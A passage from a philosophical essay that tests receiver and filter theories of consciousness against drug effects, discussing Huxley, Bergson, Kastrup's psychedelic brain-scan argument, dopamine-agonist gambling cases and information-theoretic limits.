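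Schiller made the same argument about brain injuries. He thought that when a man loses consciousness after a brain injury, it is "clearly as good an explanation" to say that the injury destroyed the means by which consciousness showed itself as to say that it destroyed the seat of consciousness. Someone who shares his view can say the same of an anaesthetic, except that the drug disables the mechanism temporarily.

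Propofol could stop a patient's consciousness from "showing itself" in two senses. In the first, it hides her consciousness from other people. She is then awake inside and, unless the drug also wipes out her memory, should be able to describe the operation afterwards. In the second, it stops consciousness from reaching her at all, so she has no experience to remember. The second reading fits her report much better. Carter seems to prefer it too, since he compares the manifestation of consciousness to the pictures and sounds on a television, not to the signal. But on that reading, everything we would ordinarily call the patient's experience stopped when the drug took effect, so the receiver theorist and the production theorist disagree only about whether something else continued.

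Schiller thought that some facts favoured his view. People sometimes recover an ability after a brain injury even though the damaged part hasn't healed, because other parts of the brain have taken over its work. He thought the easiest explanation was that consciousness had turned those parts into a substitute mechanism. That isn't obviously easier than supposing that the brain can reorganise itself, much as drivers find other routes when a road closes without anyone directing them. The argument also has little bearing on drugs, because a drinker sobers up when the alcohol leaves his body, without other parts of the brain having to take over.

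Schiller's remarks about memory cause him more trouble. He reasoned that if the body holds consciousness back, then forgetting is what needs an explanation, and "it will be with our brain that we are enabled to forget". He cited the extraordinary memories that people report when they nearly drown. If he is right, a drug that impairs the brain should make forgetting harder, yet a heavy drinker may wake with no memory of half the evening. Schiller could say that alcohol impairs speech and balance but spares the machinery of forgetting, or even makes it work better. That is possible, but his theory gives no reason to expect it. On the production view, alcohol interferes with the processes that store memories, so the drinker has nothing to recall.

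### The radio in the sand

The neuroscientist David Eagleman tells a modern version of the receiver story in his book *Incognito*, which Novella's post quotes at length. A man who has never heard of radio waves finds a transistor radio in the sand. He turns the knobs and hears voices. Curious, he takes off the back and pulls out wires. The voices stop when he removes the green wire and return when he puts it back. Removing the black wire garbles them, and removing the yellow one reduces them to a whisper. After trying all the combinations, he concludes that the voices depend entirely on the circuitry.

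He then spends his life studying how wires make voices. When a young person asks how loops of electrical signals can produce conversation, he admits he doesn't know but insists that his science is close to an answer. He has never seen a radio tower and can't imagine one.

Reality Sandwich's *An Imperfect Receiver* reproduces a passage in which Eagleman writes, "I'm not asserting that the brain is like a radio", and adds only that it could be true and that nothing in current science rules it out. He also says that if the man dreamed up invisible waves, others could fairly tell him that the burden of proof was his. Jeffrey Kripal, a historian of religions, goes further. He thinks that the history of religions suggests, "though hardly prove[s]", that the brain sometimes picks up a signal from beyond the human world. People who cite Eagleman in support of the receiver view are taking Kripal's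 position.

The story works because the reader knows about radio towers and the man doesn't. If he had found a music box instead, he could have pulled out its pins one by one, noticed that particular notes went missing, and concluded that the tune came from the mechanism. He would have reasoned in the same way and been right. So he couldn't tell from his experiments whether he had a radio or a music box. Drug experiments leave us in a similar position with the brain, but that is no reason to think the brain is more like the radio.

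Besides pulling out wires, the man could have carried the radio deep into a cave or shut it in a metal box. The voices would have faded, and he might have begun to suspect that something was reaching the radio from outside. Hospitals shield MRI rooms against radio waves, and patients inside remain conscious. That rules out ordinary radio as the carrier of consciousness, but hardly any receiver theorists think it is the carrier. Most of them don't say what the carrier is, so nobody knows what material would shield a brain from it.

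### Compatible with the evidence, but not supported by it

Descartes, James, Schiller and Eagleman give good reasons to deny that drug effects strictly prove the production view, but they haven't shown that these effects are evidence for a receiver. The effects are compatible with both views, just as a man's presence in Leeds on the night of a burglary there is compatible with both his guilt and his innocence. The police would need other evidence to charge him.

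James recognized this and thought he had other evidence. He believed that at least some reports of clairvoyance, apparitions and mediums were true. A medium might know a stranger's private affairs without having learned them through the senses or worked them out. James said it is hard to see where that knowledge would come from on the production view. On the transmission theory, it already exists elsewhere and only has to reach the medium.

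This is the right kind of evidence to look for, because the man in the desert would have very good reason to believe in a distant source if the voices kept accurately describing events in a city he had never visited. But according to Internet Infidels, a committee of the US National Research Council reported in 1988 that 130 years of research had given no scientific justification for believing in such phenomena.

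Robert Thouless, a former president of the Society for Psychical Research, left encrypted messages as a test, hoping to send the keys through a medium after he died. After his death in 1984, the society received about a hundred suggested keys, some from mediums, and none worked. In 1995 James Gillogly cracked one of the messages with a computer program that tried pairs of ordinary words, and found that the key was "black beauty".

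## The case that psychedelics support a filter in the brain

James hoped that mediums would supply the evidence that drugs could not. Some later writers think psychedelics can supply it. If a psychedelic weakens the brain's ordinary work and experience becomes wider, the brain seems to filter consciousness rather than produce it, much as a border crossing lets more cars through when half its guards go home. Someone who thinks the brain produces consciousness would have to explain how it produces wider experience while its ordinary work is weakened.

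The claim that psychedelics support a filter in the brain goes well beyond Descartes and Schiller, who argued only that the effects of wine and injuries are compatible with an independent mind. The French philosopher Henri Bergson supplied the filter theory, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad recommended it to English readers, and Aldous Huxley applied it to mescaline.

### From Bergson to Broad

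Bergson thought the brain's job was to prepare action. In a lecture in *Mind-Energy*, he called it "the organ of attention to life", meaning that it readies the body's movements and keeps the mind on whatever matters for acting. He compared its work to the movements of a conductor's baton, which keep time for the symphony but contain far less than the symphony does. He thought mental life likewise contained far more than the brain.

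Bergson looked for evidence in disorders of memory. People with progressive aphasia, who gradually lose their words, tend to lose proper names first, then common nouns, then adjectives and finally verbs. He argued that if the brain stored words, the order should depend on where the damage started, yet it was always the same. He supposed instead that the brain helps us recall a word by preparing movements connected with it, and that verbs survive longest because they name actions the body can mimic. He also noted that a strong emotion sometimes brings back a word that had seemed permanently lost.

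This is decent evidence that damage can block recall without erasing the memory. But the memory may have stayed in the brain, as books stay in a library when its catalogue burns, so this is weak evidence that the memory was ever outside the brain.

Bergson treated poisons in the same way. He thought a toxin deranges only the mechanism that connects the mind with things, not the mind itself. Just as a slightly loosened cable is enough to set a boat rocking, a slight change in the brain could leave a mind reeling even though its reasoning is sound. This matches Descartes's craftsman, but Bergson also thought that the mechanism shuts things out. Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes, who traces Huxley's debt to Bergson in a chapter of Lovering's *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophy and Psychoactive Drug Use* (2024), quotes a passage in which Bergson calls the body a filter. When its mechanisms go wrong, he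 wrote, a door opens a little, and what enters from outside may come from a "beyond". Bergson later suggested that nitrous oxide brought on mystical experience by removing an obstacle.

Similarly, he thought people who face sudden death see their whole past unroll because they lose interest in acting, so the brain stops holding back useless memories. Sjöstedt-Hughes suggests that drugs may have the same effect, and quotes Thomas De Quincey, who wrote that opium revived the smallest incidents of his childhood. But even if De Quincey's memories were accurate, his brain could have stored them.

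Another problem is that Bergson's theory has to explain both a madman's delusion of persecution and a mystic's insight by the same loosening of the brain's filter. Bergson may be right that both occur, but he gives no way of telling which to expect from a particular drug.

Broad took up the theory in a paper on psychical research in the late 1940s. He believed that experiments had established telepathy and clairvoyance, and he thought they would be easier to understand if the brain shut out knowledge than if it generated experience. His evidence came partly from card-guessing tests by the researcher S. G. Soal, but Webb (2023), in *Nested hermeneutics*, notes that Betty Markwick later showed Soal had manipulated the cards and the data.

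Huxley quoted Broad's recommendation but left out a word. Broad had written that each person is "potentially" capable of remembering everything that has happened to them and perceiving everything that is happening anywhere in the universe. The omission does little harm, because Huxley uses "potentially" in his next sentence. A more serious problem is that Broad had misread Bergson, who explicitly rejected the part about perception, as Sjöstedt-Hughes points out. Webb argues that Huxley's use of the quotation implies more support from both philosophers than they gave.

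### Huxley's valve and the missing sugar

Huxley was dismissive of Bergson for most of his life, and according to Sjöstedt-Hughes he was still criticising him in 1952. Then, on 10 April 1953, he wrote to the psychiatrist Humphry Osmond that the best working theory of the mind would have to follow Bergson to some extent. In the same letter he suggested that mescaline inhibits ordinary brain activity. He didn't take mescaline until 4 May, with Osmond's help, so the experience can't have been what first persuaded him of the theory.

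Huxley was quite wrong about what the experience would be like, though. In *The Doors of Perception*, Huxley (1954) writes that he expected to lie with his eyes shut and watch jewelled buildings and heroic figures, but after swallowing four-tenths of a gram of mescaline he saw only coloured lights and shapes behind his eyelids. The great change was in how the room looked. Three flowers in a small vase seemed to shine with their own light, and he spent several minutes absorbed in the bamboo legs of a chair. So expectation doesn't account for everything he saw, even if it shaped how he interpreted it afterwards.

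Huxley's explanation starts from the idea that each of us is potentially "Mind at Large", a consciousness of everything. Nobody could survive while attending to everything, so the brain and nervous system act as a reducing valve and let through only "a measly trickle" of practical use. He proposed that mescaline weakens this valve by inhibiting the production of enzymes that regulate the supply of glucose to brain cells, which leaves the brain with less sugar than it needs. In his account, the ego then weakens and neglects routine tasks. It also loses interest in space and time, which matter mostly to a creature trying to get things done, and Mind at Large seeps past the valve.

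Huxley thought this fitted the reports of the few people who had taken mescaline under supervision. They see colours more intensely and notice shades they normally miss. They care little about where things are, and even less about the time, and see no reason to do anything in particular. But they can still remember and think straight. When Huxley listened to recordings of his own conversation on mescaline, he found himself no stupider than usual.

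The loss of will fits a theory on which the drug weakens the practical part of the mind, but a shortage of glucose wouldn't explain the clear thinking. People with diabetes who inject too much insulin run short of glucose, become confused and may pass out. They don't usually find deep significance in ordinary objects. The experiments with ketanserin also suggest that the drug acts through the serotonin 2A receptor instead.

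Huxley's claim about glucose gave physiologists a way to check the valve. He could have dropped that claim and kept the valve, but then the only sign that the valve had opened would be that experience had widened, which is what the valve was supposed to explain.

Huxley also described a drug's effect in two ways. Sometimes he wrote that the valve is "no longer watertight", and elsewhere that drugs can open a "by-pass" around it, like the one he thought certain people are born with. A leaking valve should show up as impaired brain activity, which gives a reason to expect a quieter brain. A by-pass gives no such reason, because the valve goes on working.

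### Kastrup's argument from brain scans

Almost sixty years after Huxley's letter, brain scans seemed to provide the missing measurement. In a 2012 study, researchers found that psilocybin reduced cerebral blood flow, the rate at which blood passes through brain tissue, and did not increase it anywhere. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that this came "to the great surprise of many".

The idealist Bernardo Kastrup built an argument on that study and a later one of LSD. Kastrup (2016), in *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, aims it at physicalism, by which he means the version of the production view on which brain activity constitutes experience. In outline, it runs:

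1. A richer experience contains more information. The person can tell more qualities apart, and the qualities change more often. Fireworks are richer in this sense than an overcast night sky.
2. Psychedelic experiences are much richer than ordinary ones.
3. If brain activity constitutes experience, a richer experience requires more activity in its neural correlates, the brain activity that goes with that particular experience. Unconscious brain activity can still fall.
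4. Scans of people on psychedelics show reductions in activity, and no conclusive increase where the neural correlates should be.
5. A physicalist might say that the increases happened but that falling unconscious activity in the same places masked them. Or a physicalist might say that the trip is always running unconsciously and the drug merely brings it into awareness. Both hypotheses are implausible.
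6. So it is unclear how physicalism can accommodate the scans.

Kastrup's argument is more careful than the slogan that less brain means more mind. He accepts that physicalism allows total brain activity to fall while experience becomes richer, for instance if the drug quietens processes that normally inhibit the neural correlates of experience.

Neuroscientists disagree about line 4. Anil Seth, Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues write in Scientific American's *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness* that other studies have not replicated the fall in blood flow well. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* reports that psychedelics alter the link between blood flow and neural activity. Even if Kastrup is right about the scans, the rest of the argument has problems.

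Whether line 2 is true depends on what counts as rich. Kastrup cites a 2006 study in which 67% of participants ranked a psychedelic experience among the five most spiritually significant of their lives. However, an experience can be significant without containing much information, as when a one-sentence phone call tells someone that a parent has died. Huxley's chair legs seem to be another example, since he found enormous meaning in a fairly plain sight. But he also noticed many new shades of colour, and the volunteers in the 2012 study reported complex hallucinations. So line 2 is probably true of many trips, though the 67% figure doesn't show this.

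Line 3 is the weakest, though Kastrup calls it "an inescapable implication of physicalism". Following the mathematician Claude Shannon, he treats information as a measure of how many different states one can discern in a system. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time. If they always fire together, the pair has two possible states, both on or both off, and carries 1 bit of information. If they fire independently, the pair has four equally likely states and carries 2 bits, even though neither neuron fires more often.

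Information can even rise while firing falls. A neuron that fires a fraction p of the time carries, at each moment,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. When p is 0.2, that comes to about 0.72. Two independent neurons that each fire a fifth of the time therefore carry about 1.44 bits between them. Compared with two neurons that fire in unison half the time, they fire 60% less and carry 44% more information.

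Real brains are far more complicated, and this doesn't show that psychedelics affect the neural correlates in this way. But Kastrup claimed that physicalism rules out such an effect on first principles, and it doesn't. In an article for Reality Sandwich, he grants that a brain in which every neuron fired at once would be maximally active and carry no information. He adds that as long as no more than half the neurons are firing, more activity makes more information likely. The formula supports this, since it peaks at one half, but only if the neurons stay just as independent of one another as activity rises.

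In Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, he and the psychologist Edward Kelly reply to people who attribute the richness of psychedelic experiences to more varied brain activity. They object that the measured increases in variety are tiny, and that randomness can hardly explain experiences that are often highly structured and meaningful. The point about randomness would be a good objection to anyone who thought the experiences were just noise, but Seth and colleagues deny thinking this. They take the variety as a sign that the brain has a larger repertoire of states. Neurons can also fire independently without firing at random, for example when one responds to an edge and another to a colour.

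### Hidden increases and hidden trips

Kastrup thinks the masking hypothesis requires an unlikely coincidence. An unconscious process beside every neural correlate of consciousness would have to become less active by enough to hide the correlate's increase in activity. This would be much less of a coincidence if the drug caused both changes. Inhibitory neurons lie among excitatory ones throughout the cortex, so a drug that suppressed the inhibitory cells might make the excitatory cells near them more active. But a physicalist shouldn't assume that the two changes would cancel out on a scan.

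He is more persuasive when he objects to the idea of a trip that never stops. People on psychedelics report death, rebirth and conversations with alien beings, and he can't see why evolution would have left us with brains that waste energy producing such things when nobody experiences them. But the hypothesis needn't involve a complete hidden trip. If Nutt is right about the geometric patterns, for example, they come from activity that helps to build every ordinary scene and would be going on anyway.

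Kastrup also compares psychedelics with dreams. In 2013, researchers scanned people as they slept and could identify the brain activity that went with dreaming of something as ordinary as a bronze statue. If a vast trip were always running in the background, he argues, such a slight dream would be undetectable against it. It also seems very odd that a scan can pick up a dreamed statue but not one of the most significant experiences of a person's life.

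This comparison, the most memorable part of his case, isn't fair. The dream researchers decoded what people dreamed about by matching dreams to patterns of brain activity, and a pattern can change without total activity going up. Dreamers also start from sleep, while volunteers who have taken a placebo are already awake, with plenty of experience and brain activity, so a further increase would be harder to detect. And the people who ranked their trips so highly were in a different study from the people in the scanner.

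Kastrup concludes only that physicalism is in difficulty. He concedes that the results do not "outright refute physicalism", because later studies may change the evidence and someone may think of a better hypothesis. He is less cautious in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness*, where he writes that the results "contradict" physicalism and that activity does not increase anywhere beyond measurement error. His paper had reported more blood flow in the visual cortex on LSD, but he discounted it there because magnetoencephalography, which measures neural activity more directly through its magnetic fields, showed reductions.

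### What the filter holds back

Even if psychedelics do lift some restriction on experience, a filter theorist still has to show that what comes through was outside the brain. As Kastrup and Kelly acknowledge, neuroscientists who favour the production view also talk of a reducing valve but assume that everything it holds back comes from elsewhere in the brain. The filter theorist's case therefore depends heavily on line 3 of Kastrup's argument, because if the brain's own activity could supply the extra richness, the valve could be entirely inside the head.

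Kastrup (2014), in *The 'brain as receiver'*, accepts the word "receiver" for brevity but prefers "filter", and means both as metaphors. He rejects a literal receiver because it would imply dualism, and he is an idealist. On his view, the brain is how a localised mind appears, much as a whirlpool, which doesn't generate water, is how water appears when its flow becomes localised. Kastrup (2011) considers the objection that a filter of consciousness can't consist of consciousness, since a coffee filter doesn't consist of coffee. He answers that a whirlpool consists of water and still traps some of it in one place.

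Kastrup also thinks the receiver comparison would eventually break down if scientists could go on switching ever more specific mental abilities on and off by manipulating the brain. He leaves open whether they have reached that point. Such findings would not threaten his idealism, because he regards a physical intervention in the brain as itself a process in consciousness. On this view, a drug interferes with experience in much the way that a thought interferes with an emotion.

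The scans ought to puzzle Kastrup too. In the same essay, he compares brain activity to flames, which are how combustion looks from the outside. A bigger fire normally has bigger flames, so a richer experience should look like more brain activity. The whirlpool suggests the opposite, because water spreads out as a whirlpool weakens. He needs something like the flames to explain why brain activity matches ordinary experience so closely, and something like the whirlpool to explain psychedelics. Perhaps he could combine them, but we can't use either image to predict when a richer experience will come with more brain activity and when it will come with less.

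### Which way the barrier moves

James would have expected a busy brain, since he wrote that the barrier to consciousness sinks low "when the brain is in full activity". He linked this to the psychologist Gustav Fechner's idea of a threshold, the degree of activity that consciousness requires. The threshold falls in states of great lucidity, when we become conscious of things we would otherwise miss, and rises when we are drowsy.

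Huxley thought psychedelics support the view that the brain filters consciousness, and Kastrup agrees. In the magazine Reality Sandwich, Kastrup lists psychedelics with hyperventilation, strangulation, cardiac arrest and brain damage as things that reduce brain activity and accompany expanded consciousness. Anaesthetics are an obvious problem for this argument because they also reduce brain activity but make people unconscious.

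Kastrup's own writings also come closer to James's view at one point. He suggests that the filter's constraints relax as nervous systems grow more complex, starting from a roundworm with 302 neurons. He isn't contradicting himself, because complexity isn't the same as activity, but on this account experience widens both as a brain becomes more complex and as it shuts down. He accepts something close to this, since he says that the broadest possible nervous system would be the size of the universe and would amount to no nervous system at all.

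Kastrup and Kelly write that a reducing valve explains the reductions in brain activity more naturally than physicalism does. But only Huxley's version of the filter view predicted those reductions. If the 2012 scans had shown increased activity across the whole brain, a filter theorist could have quoted James instead, so the reductions don't confirm a prediction of the filter view in general.

Huxley deserves some credit for suggesting that mescaline inhibits ordinary brain activity before anyone could check, and the scans that later seemed to support him surprised many neuroscientists. But he based the suggestion on a sugar shortage in the brain that probably doesn't occur, and his idea of a by-pass would have let him explain increased brain activity as well. The credit also depends on whether psychedelics do lower brain activity. If they don't, defenders of the filter view can return to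 James's version, but they would have to give up the claim that the view predicted the scan results.

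## Whether a receiver can explain changes in thought and character

Drugs seem to change people's minds, and Steven Novella thinks this counts heavily against the receiver view. A dirty lens, by comparison, blurs a picture but doesn't change the minds of the people in it.

*The Brain Is Not a Receiver* points out that people who compare the brain to a television talk about altering its reception, volume or channel. It asks whether anyone could rewire a television "in order to change the plot of a TV program", turn a sitcom into a drama, give the characters new lines or make one of them twitch. It argues that changes in the brain make comparable changes to the mind. Damage to one circuit can convince people that impostors have replaced their relatives, because the familiar faces no longer stir the usual feelings. After a stroke, a few people feel an extra arm that doesn't exist. A seizure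 can make someone hear a particular piece of music or feel connected to the universe, depending on where in the brain it occurs.

Novella's challenge is hardest to meet when one part of a person's thought or character changes and the rest stays the same. A man who decides that his wife is an impostor, for example, still knows his own name, his address and how to make tea. One reply is that a television can turn a sitcom into a drama if someone changes the channel. However, changing the channel replaces everything at once, including the cast. Novella's examples are strokes and seizures, but some drugs also cause such selective changes, and doctors can stop a drug and see whether the change reverses.

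### From cards to slot machines

*Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* describes a man who had played cards with friends since he was 20, usually twice a week, without losing much. At 46 he developed the first signs of Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that make dopamine. His doctors prescribed levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and pramipexole, which activates dopamine receptors. At 52 he switched from cards to slot machines. He gambled alone, every day and through the night, and within a few months his family was short of money. He also began to collect rubbish and store it at home.

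His illness was getting worse at the time, so his case alone can't show that pramipexole was to blame. But other patients had similar stories. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) describes 11 people who became compulsive gamblers while taking a dopamine agonist, nine of them on pramipexole. According to the drug-safety guide Worst Pills, Best Pills, four of the 11 had never gambled before. Psychiatric Times' *Dopamine Agonists, Pathologic Gambling, and Parkinson Disease* reports that in all eight patients the researchers could follow up, the compulsive gambling stopped abruptly when they reduced the drug or came off it.

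Eleven patients who came to one clinic's attention are not enough to establish how common the problem is. Corvol (2019), in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, reports on 411 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years about impulse control disorders, which include compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour. Among patients who had no such disorder at the start, about 52% of those who ever took a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, against 12% of those who never did. The disorders were more common with higher doses and with longer treatment. Levodopa, which also acts through dopamine, was not strongly associated with them. The patients were fairly young for people with Parkinson's, and Medical Xpress' *Half of those on Parkinson's drugs may develop impulse control problems* (2018) notes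 that this may have inflated the rates.

Gambling alone is much rarer. Wolfschlag and Håkansson (2021), in *Increased risk for developing gambling disorder under the treatment with pramipexole*, cite a North American study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's, in which 6.9% of those on dopamine agonists had a gambling disorder. In their own study of Swedish medical registers, people on agonists had about three times the odds of a gambling diagnosis compared with people on other drugs that act on dopamine. However, 23 of the 104 gamblers on agonists had not been prescribed them before their diagnosis, so the drug probably didn't cause every case.

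Doctors also give dopamine agonists to people with prolactinomas, which are benign tumours of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* describes a study in which 8% of patients on these drugs showed compulsive sexual behaviour, while none of the comparison group did. This makes it hard to attribute such behaviour entirely to Parkinson's, although the dose did not predict who was affected.

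None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence that psychedelics act through the serotonin 2A receptor. Still, the dose effect and the recoveries make it very likely that dopamine agonists turn some people into compulsive gamblers.

There is also a plausible account of why they gamble rather than, say, take up the violin. Wolfschlag and Håkansson describe a theory in which dopamine signals how far a reward differs from what the brain expected:

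prediction error = reward received − reward expected.

Someone who gets the same wage every Friday soon expects it, and the prediction error falls to zero. A slot machine pays out unpredictably, so a win is always better than expected and the brain keeps raising the value it puts on playing. A drug that overstimulates this system might make the problem worse. Wolfschlag and Håkansson warn that the findings on dopamine in gamblers conflict, so this explanation may not be right. But it is the sort Novella needs because it connects a chemical to a particular change in behavior.

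### Alcohol, delirium and MDMA

There is little evidence that alcohol changes people's moral values, though it may seem an even better example because most people know someone who becomes quarrelsome or sentimental after a few drinks.

Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski (2023), in *Alcohol and morality*, randomly assigned people in Poland to three groups. The first had a strong alcoholic drink, about 110 grams of spirits for someone weighing 70 kilograms. The second had juice that smelled of alcohol and believed it was alcoholic, and the third had juice and knew it was just juice. The researchers then asked how much they would have to be paid to do various unpleasant things, such as kicking a dog hard in the head. A score of 7 meant they wouldn't do it for any amount of money.

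On questions about harming others, the drinkers averaged 6.01, the people who only thought they had drunk alcohol averaged 6.03, and the people who knew they had juice averaged 6.33. Believing they had drunk alcohol seems to have lowered people's scores about as much as drinking it did, although the paper's subtitle attributes the change to one alcoholic drink. On questions about degrading or disgusting acts, the drinkers again scored lower than the people who knew they had juice, but the researchers report no significant difference between real and pretend alcohol.

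*Beyond Trolleyology* describes earlier research in which people with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save several. Later experiments listed by Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, including one of their own, found no effect of alcohol on such judgements. Alcohol does clearly weaken self-control, slow reactions and impair memory. A drunk man may hit someone because he has stopped thinking about the consequences, even though his view of hitting people hasn't changed. A receiver theorist can blame poor reception for this more easily than for a new passion for slot machines.

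Delirium also partly resembles poor reception. Atropine and scopolamine block one family of receptors for acetylcholine, a transmitter that neurons use in attention and memory, and high doses can leave people unsure where they are and unable to follow a conversation. But a delirious patient may also chat with a visitor who isn't there, whereas static on a television doesn't usually add a new character for the others to talk to. Physostigmine, a drug that slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, can sometimes stop the hallucination and restore clear conversation within minutes.

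MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, makes neurons release large amounts of serotonin. In placebo-controlled experiments, volunteers who took it often said that they felt friendlier and more loving, and in some of these experiments they also became worse at recognising fear in photographs of faces. Certain antidepressants block the protein that MDMA uses to release serotonin, and volunteers who take one first have a weaker experience. Most people can tell when they have had MDMA, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expect of it. Still, if the brain receives consciousness, affection for another person should be part of what it receives, yet the strength of that affection seems to depend on a protein.

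### What a passive receiver can do

Information theory, the mathematics that engineers use to study communication, gives a more exact way to state Novella's challenge. Let S be the state of the source, X the signal that reaches the brain, and Y the resulting experience. On the simplest receiver view, influence runs one way:

S → X → Y.

A drug changes the step from X to Y. It could do so in at least four ways, and each resembles something that drugs do:

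- Gain makes the signal stronger or weaker, so that Y = gX. A sedative that makes every worry fainter resembles a volume knob turned down.
- Noise adds something unrelated to the source, so that Y = X + N. The muddle of delirium is like this. Scientific American's *Do Psychedelics Expand the Mind by Reducing Brain Activity?* mentions a speculation that psychedelics make certain brain cells fire spontaneously and so put mental "noise" into the mind's eye.
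- Distortion changes the signal in a regular way, so that Y = f(X). Walls that seem to breathe on LSD are an example, and so perhaps are the less fearful faces that people see on MDMA.
- A channel change replaces one signal with another. Some people describe DMT this way, and Nautilus' *Turning the Psychedelic Experience into a Math Problem* (2026) contrasts it with LSD and psilocybin, which typically distort or enhance.

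This leaves out the eyes and ears, which also supply much of what we experience. The omission doesn't affect the argument, which is about what could come from the source.

The gambler's case fits best under gain, if a drug can amplify one part of a signal and leave the rest alone, as a bass control does. Perhaps the source sends everyone a faint taste for risk and pramipexole amplifies it. Novella doesn't consider this possibility, which explains part of the change. But the man also had new thoughts about which machines to play, where to find the money and when to go, and amplifying a signal doesn't add new content to it.

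A theorem called the data-processing inequality shows what a passive receiver can't do. It uses mutual information, written I(S; X), which measures how many bits of uncertainty about S we lose by learning X. The information that X and Y together give about S can be divided up in two ways:

I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X) = I(S; Y) + I(S; X | Y).

The vertical bar means "once we already know". On the simplest receiver view, Y depends on S only through X, so once we know X, Y tells us nothing more about S. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so

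I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X).

Experience can't contain more information about the source than the signal did. A drug in the brain doesn't change this, as long as the drug carries no information about the source.

Suppose the source has eight equally likely states, so specifying one takes three bits. The signal carries two of those bits, and a sober brain passes on one. A drug could raise that to two by making the brain lose less of the signal, which is what a filter theorist hopes for, but it could not raise it to three because the signal carries only two.

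The theorem doesn't limit how rich an experience can be. A screen full of static takes many bits to describe, but none of those bits carry information about the television studio. So a passive receiver can produce new and elaborate experiences, but anything in them that didn't come from the signal came from the receiver or its surroundings.

That leaves two explanations of the gambler's new thoughts, since pramipexole contains no information about slot machines. His brain may have put the thoughts together from its own memories and habits. In that case, the brain produces a good deal of thinking, and the receiver theorist has conceded most of Novella's position. Or the source may already have been sending a wish to play those machines, and the drug let it through. This is coherent, but the source would then have to be sending each of us many compulsions that we will never have because we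 will never take the drug.

A receiver could change the dialogue, though, and Novella would be wrong to say otherwise. A television could contain software that dubs new lines over the actors. Viewers would hear a different story while the broadcast stayed the same, but the new lines would come from inside the television.

### Special effects

Someone might compare a drug trip to the special effects in a film. The comparison is useful mainly because it supports both sides.

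Some film effects alter existing footage, as when a technician makes an actor's eyes glow or stretches the corridor behind her. If drugs work like this, the experience has a source outside the brain, as the receiver view requires. Other effects need no footage, such as a dragon that an animator builds entirely on a computer. The brain can produce a convincing experience by itself if drugs work in this second way.

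We might not be able to tell which kind of effect we were seeing by watching the film more closely, because good animators make dragons look as if they had been filmed. Similarly, the vividness of an experience, or the feeling that it came from somewhere else, is poor evidence that it did. The comparison is flawed because nobody designs a trip, so a production theorist would have to say that the brain's ordinary ways of building scenes do the animator's job.

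*Altered states of consciousness* uses a similar analogy without the animator. It imagines sprinkling a few micrograms of an alien substance onto a computer's transistors. Instead of catching fire, the computer produces a rapid stream of sounds, images and text that it has never produced before. The computer seems to be generating this material itself, but it could also be streaming it from the internet, as it would a film. Nobody knows how to disconnect a brain from a possible outside source to check.

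### A source that answers back

Novella's analogy uses a television, which never sends anything back to the studio. A telephone would suit his opponents' case better because it sends as well as receives. A fault on the line can change what the callers say without producing any of their words. For example, if one caller says "fifteen" and the other hears "fifty", she may lose her temper, and the rest of the conversation will go differently.

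So a receiver theorist can say that the link runs both ways. The brain sends the source a report, the source responds, and the drug changes the response by corrupting the report. The gambler's brain might send his mind a false report that slot machines are very rewarding, and his mind might then reasonably want to play them, just as a pilot with a faulty altimeter might climb when he is already high enough. The inequality no longer rules out such changes, because the source depends on what the receiver has just sent it.

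Any theory on which the source of consciousness thinks and chooses needs a two-way link between the source and the brain, even for sober people. Suppose a woman sees a bus coming and jumps out of the way. If she makes decisions somewhere other than in her brain, news of the bus has to reach that place and the decision has to come back. So it would be unfair to call the two-way link an excuse that receiver theorists invented to deal with drugs. William James had already described the brain as leaving marks on a larger self.

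But the link has to be extraordinarily precise. A post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities objects that very specific mental contents go with very detailed brain activity, so an outside signal would have to steer vast numbers of closely packed neurons in fine detail. The post argues that this is incompatible with ordinary physics. A commenter replies that the energy involved might be too small for present instruments to detect. That could be true, but the theory then posits both a physical influence and a reason why nobody has found it.

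The same commenter suggests, half in fun, a "full duplex" link, which carries signals in both directions at once, with an autopilot and a virtual reality generator on board. He then challenges his own suggestion by asking why we can't remember anything from the other end of the link if we really exist there. A woman on the telephone can still see her own kitchen when the line goes bad. The gambler doesn't seem to have a similar vantage point, a part of his mind that the drug can't reach and from which he could recognize that the report is wrong. He could have such a part without having access to it, but then nothing in his experience would give him a reason to believe in it.

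Recovery can also be slow. Medical Xpress reports that of the 30 patients in Corvol's study who stopped taking dopamine agonists, only half were free of their compulsions after a year. The drug would have left their blood long before then. Either their brains had changed in a lasting way, or the source had acquired the compulsions and was slow to lose them. Anyone who believes in a two-way link can give the second explanation, but it makes the source look very much like a brain.

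The psychologist Robert Epstein has published the fullest recent proposal of this kind. Epstein (2021), in *Your Brain Is Not a Computer. It Is a Transducer*, argues that the brain converts patterns from one medium into another, in both directions, as a microphone converts sound into electrical activity. He proposes that this links the brain to a place he calls the Other Side, which he thinks may be a parallel universe. He insists that he means this literally. In his version of Eagleman's radio in the sand, a seventeenth-century scientist opens a mobile phone to look for the voice inside.

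Epstein notes that people's clarity of mind varies a great deal over a day and adds, in his only sentence on drugs and alcohol, that they make it vary more. He is especially impressed by people with severe dementia who suddenly talk normally shortly before they die. He quotes other researchers who say that such rapid changes can't come from gaining or losing nerve cells, and he doesn't think changes in neural networks explain them either. He suggests instead that something may have changed on the Other Side, at the point of connection, or in the brain structures that transfer the signal.

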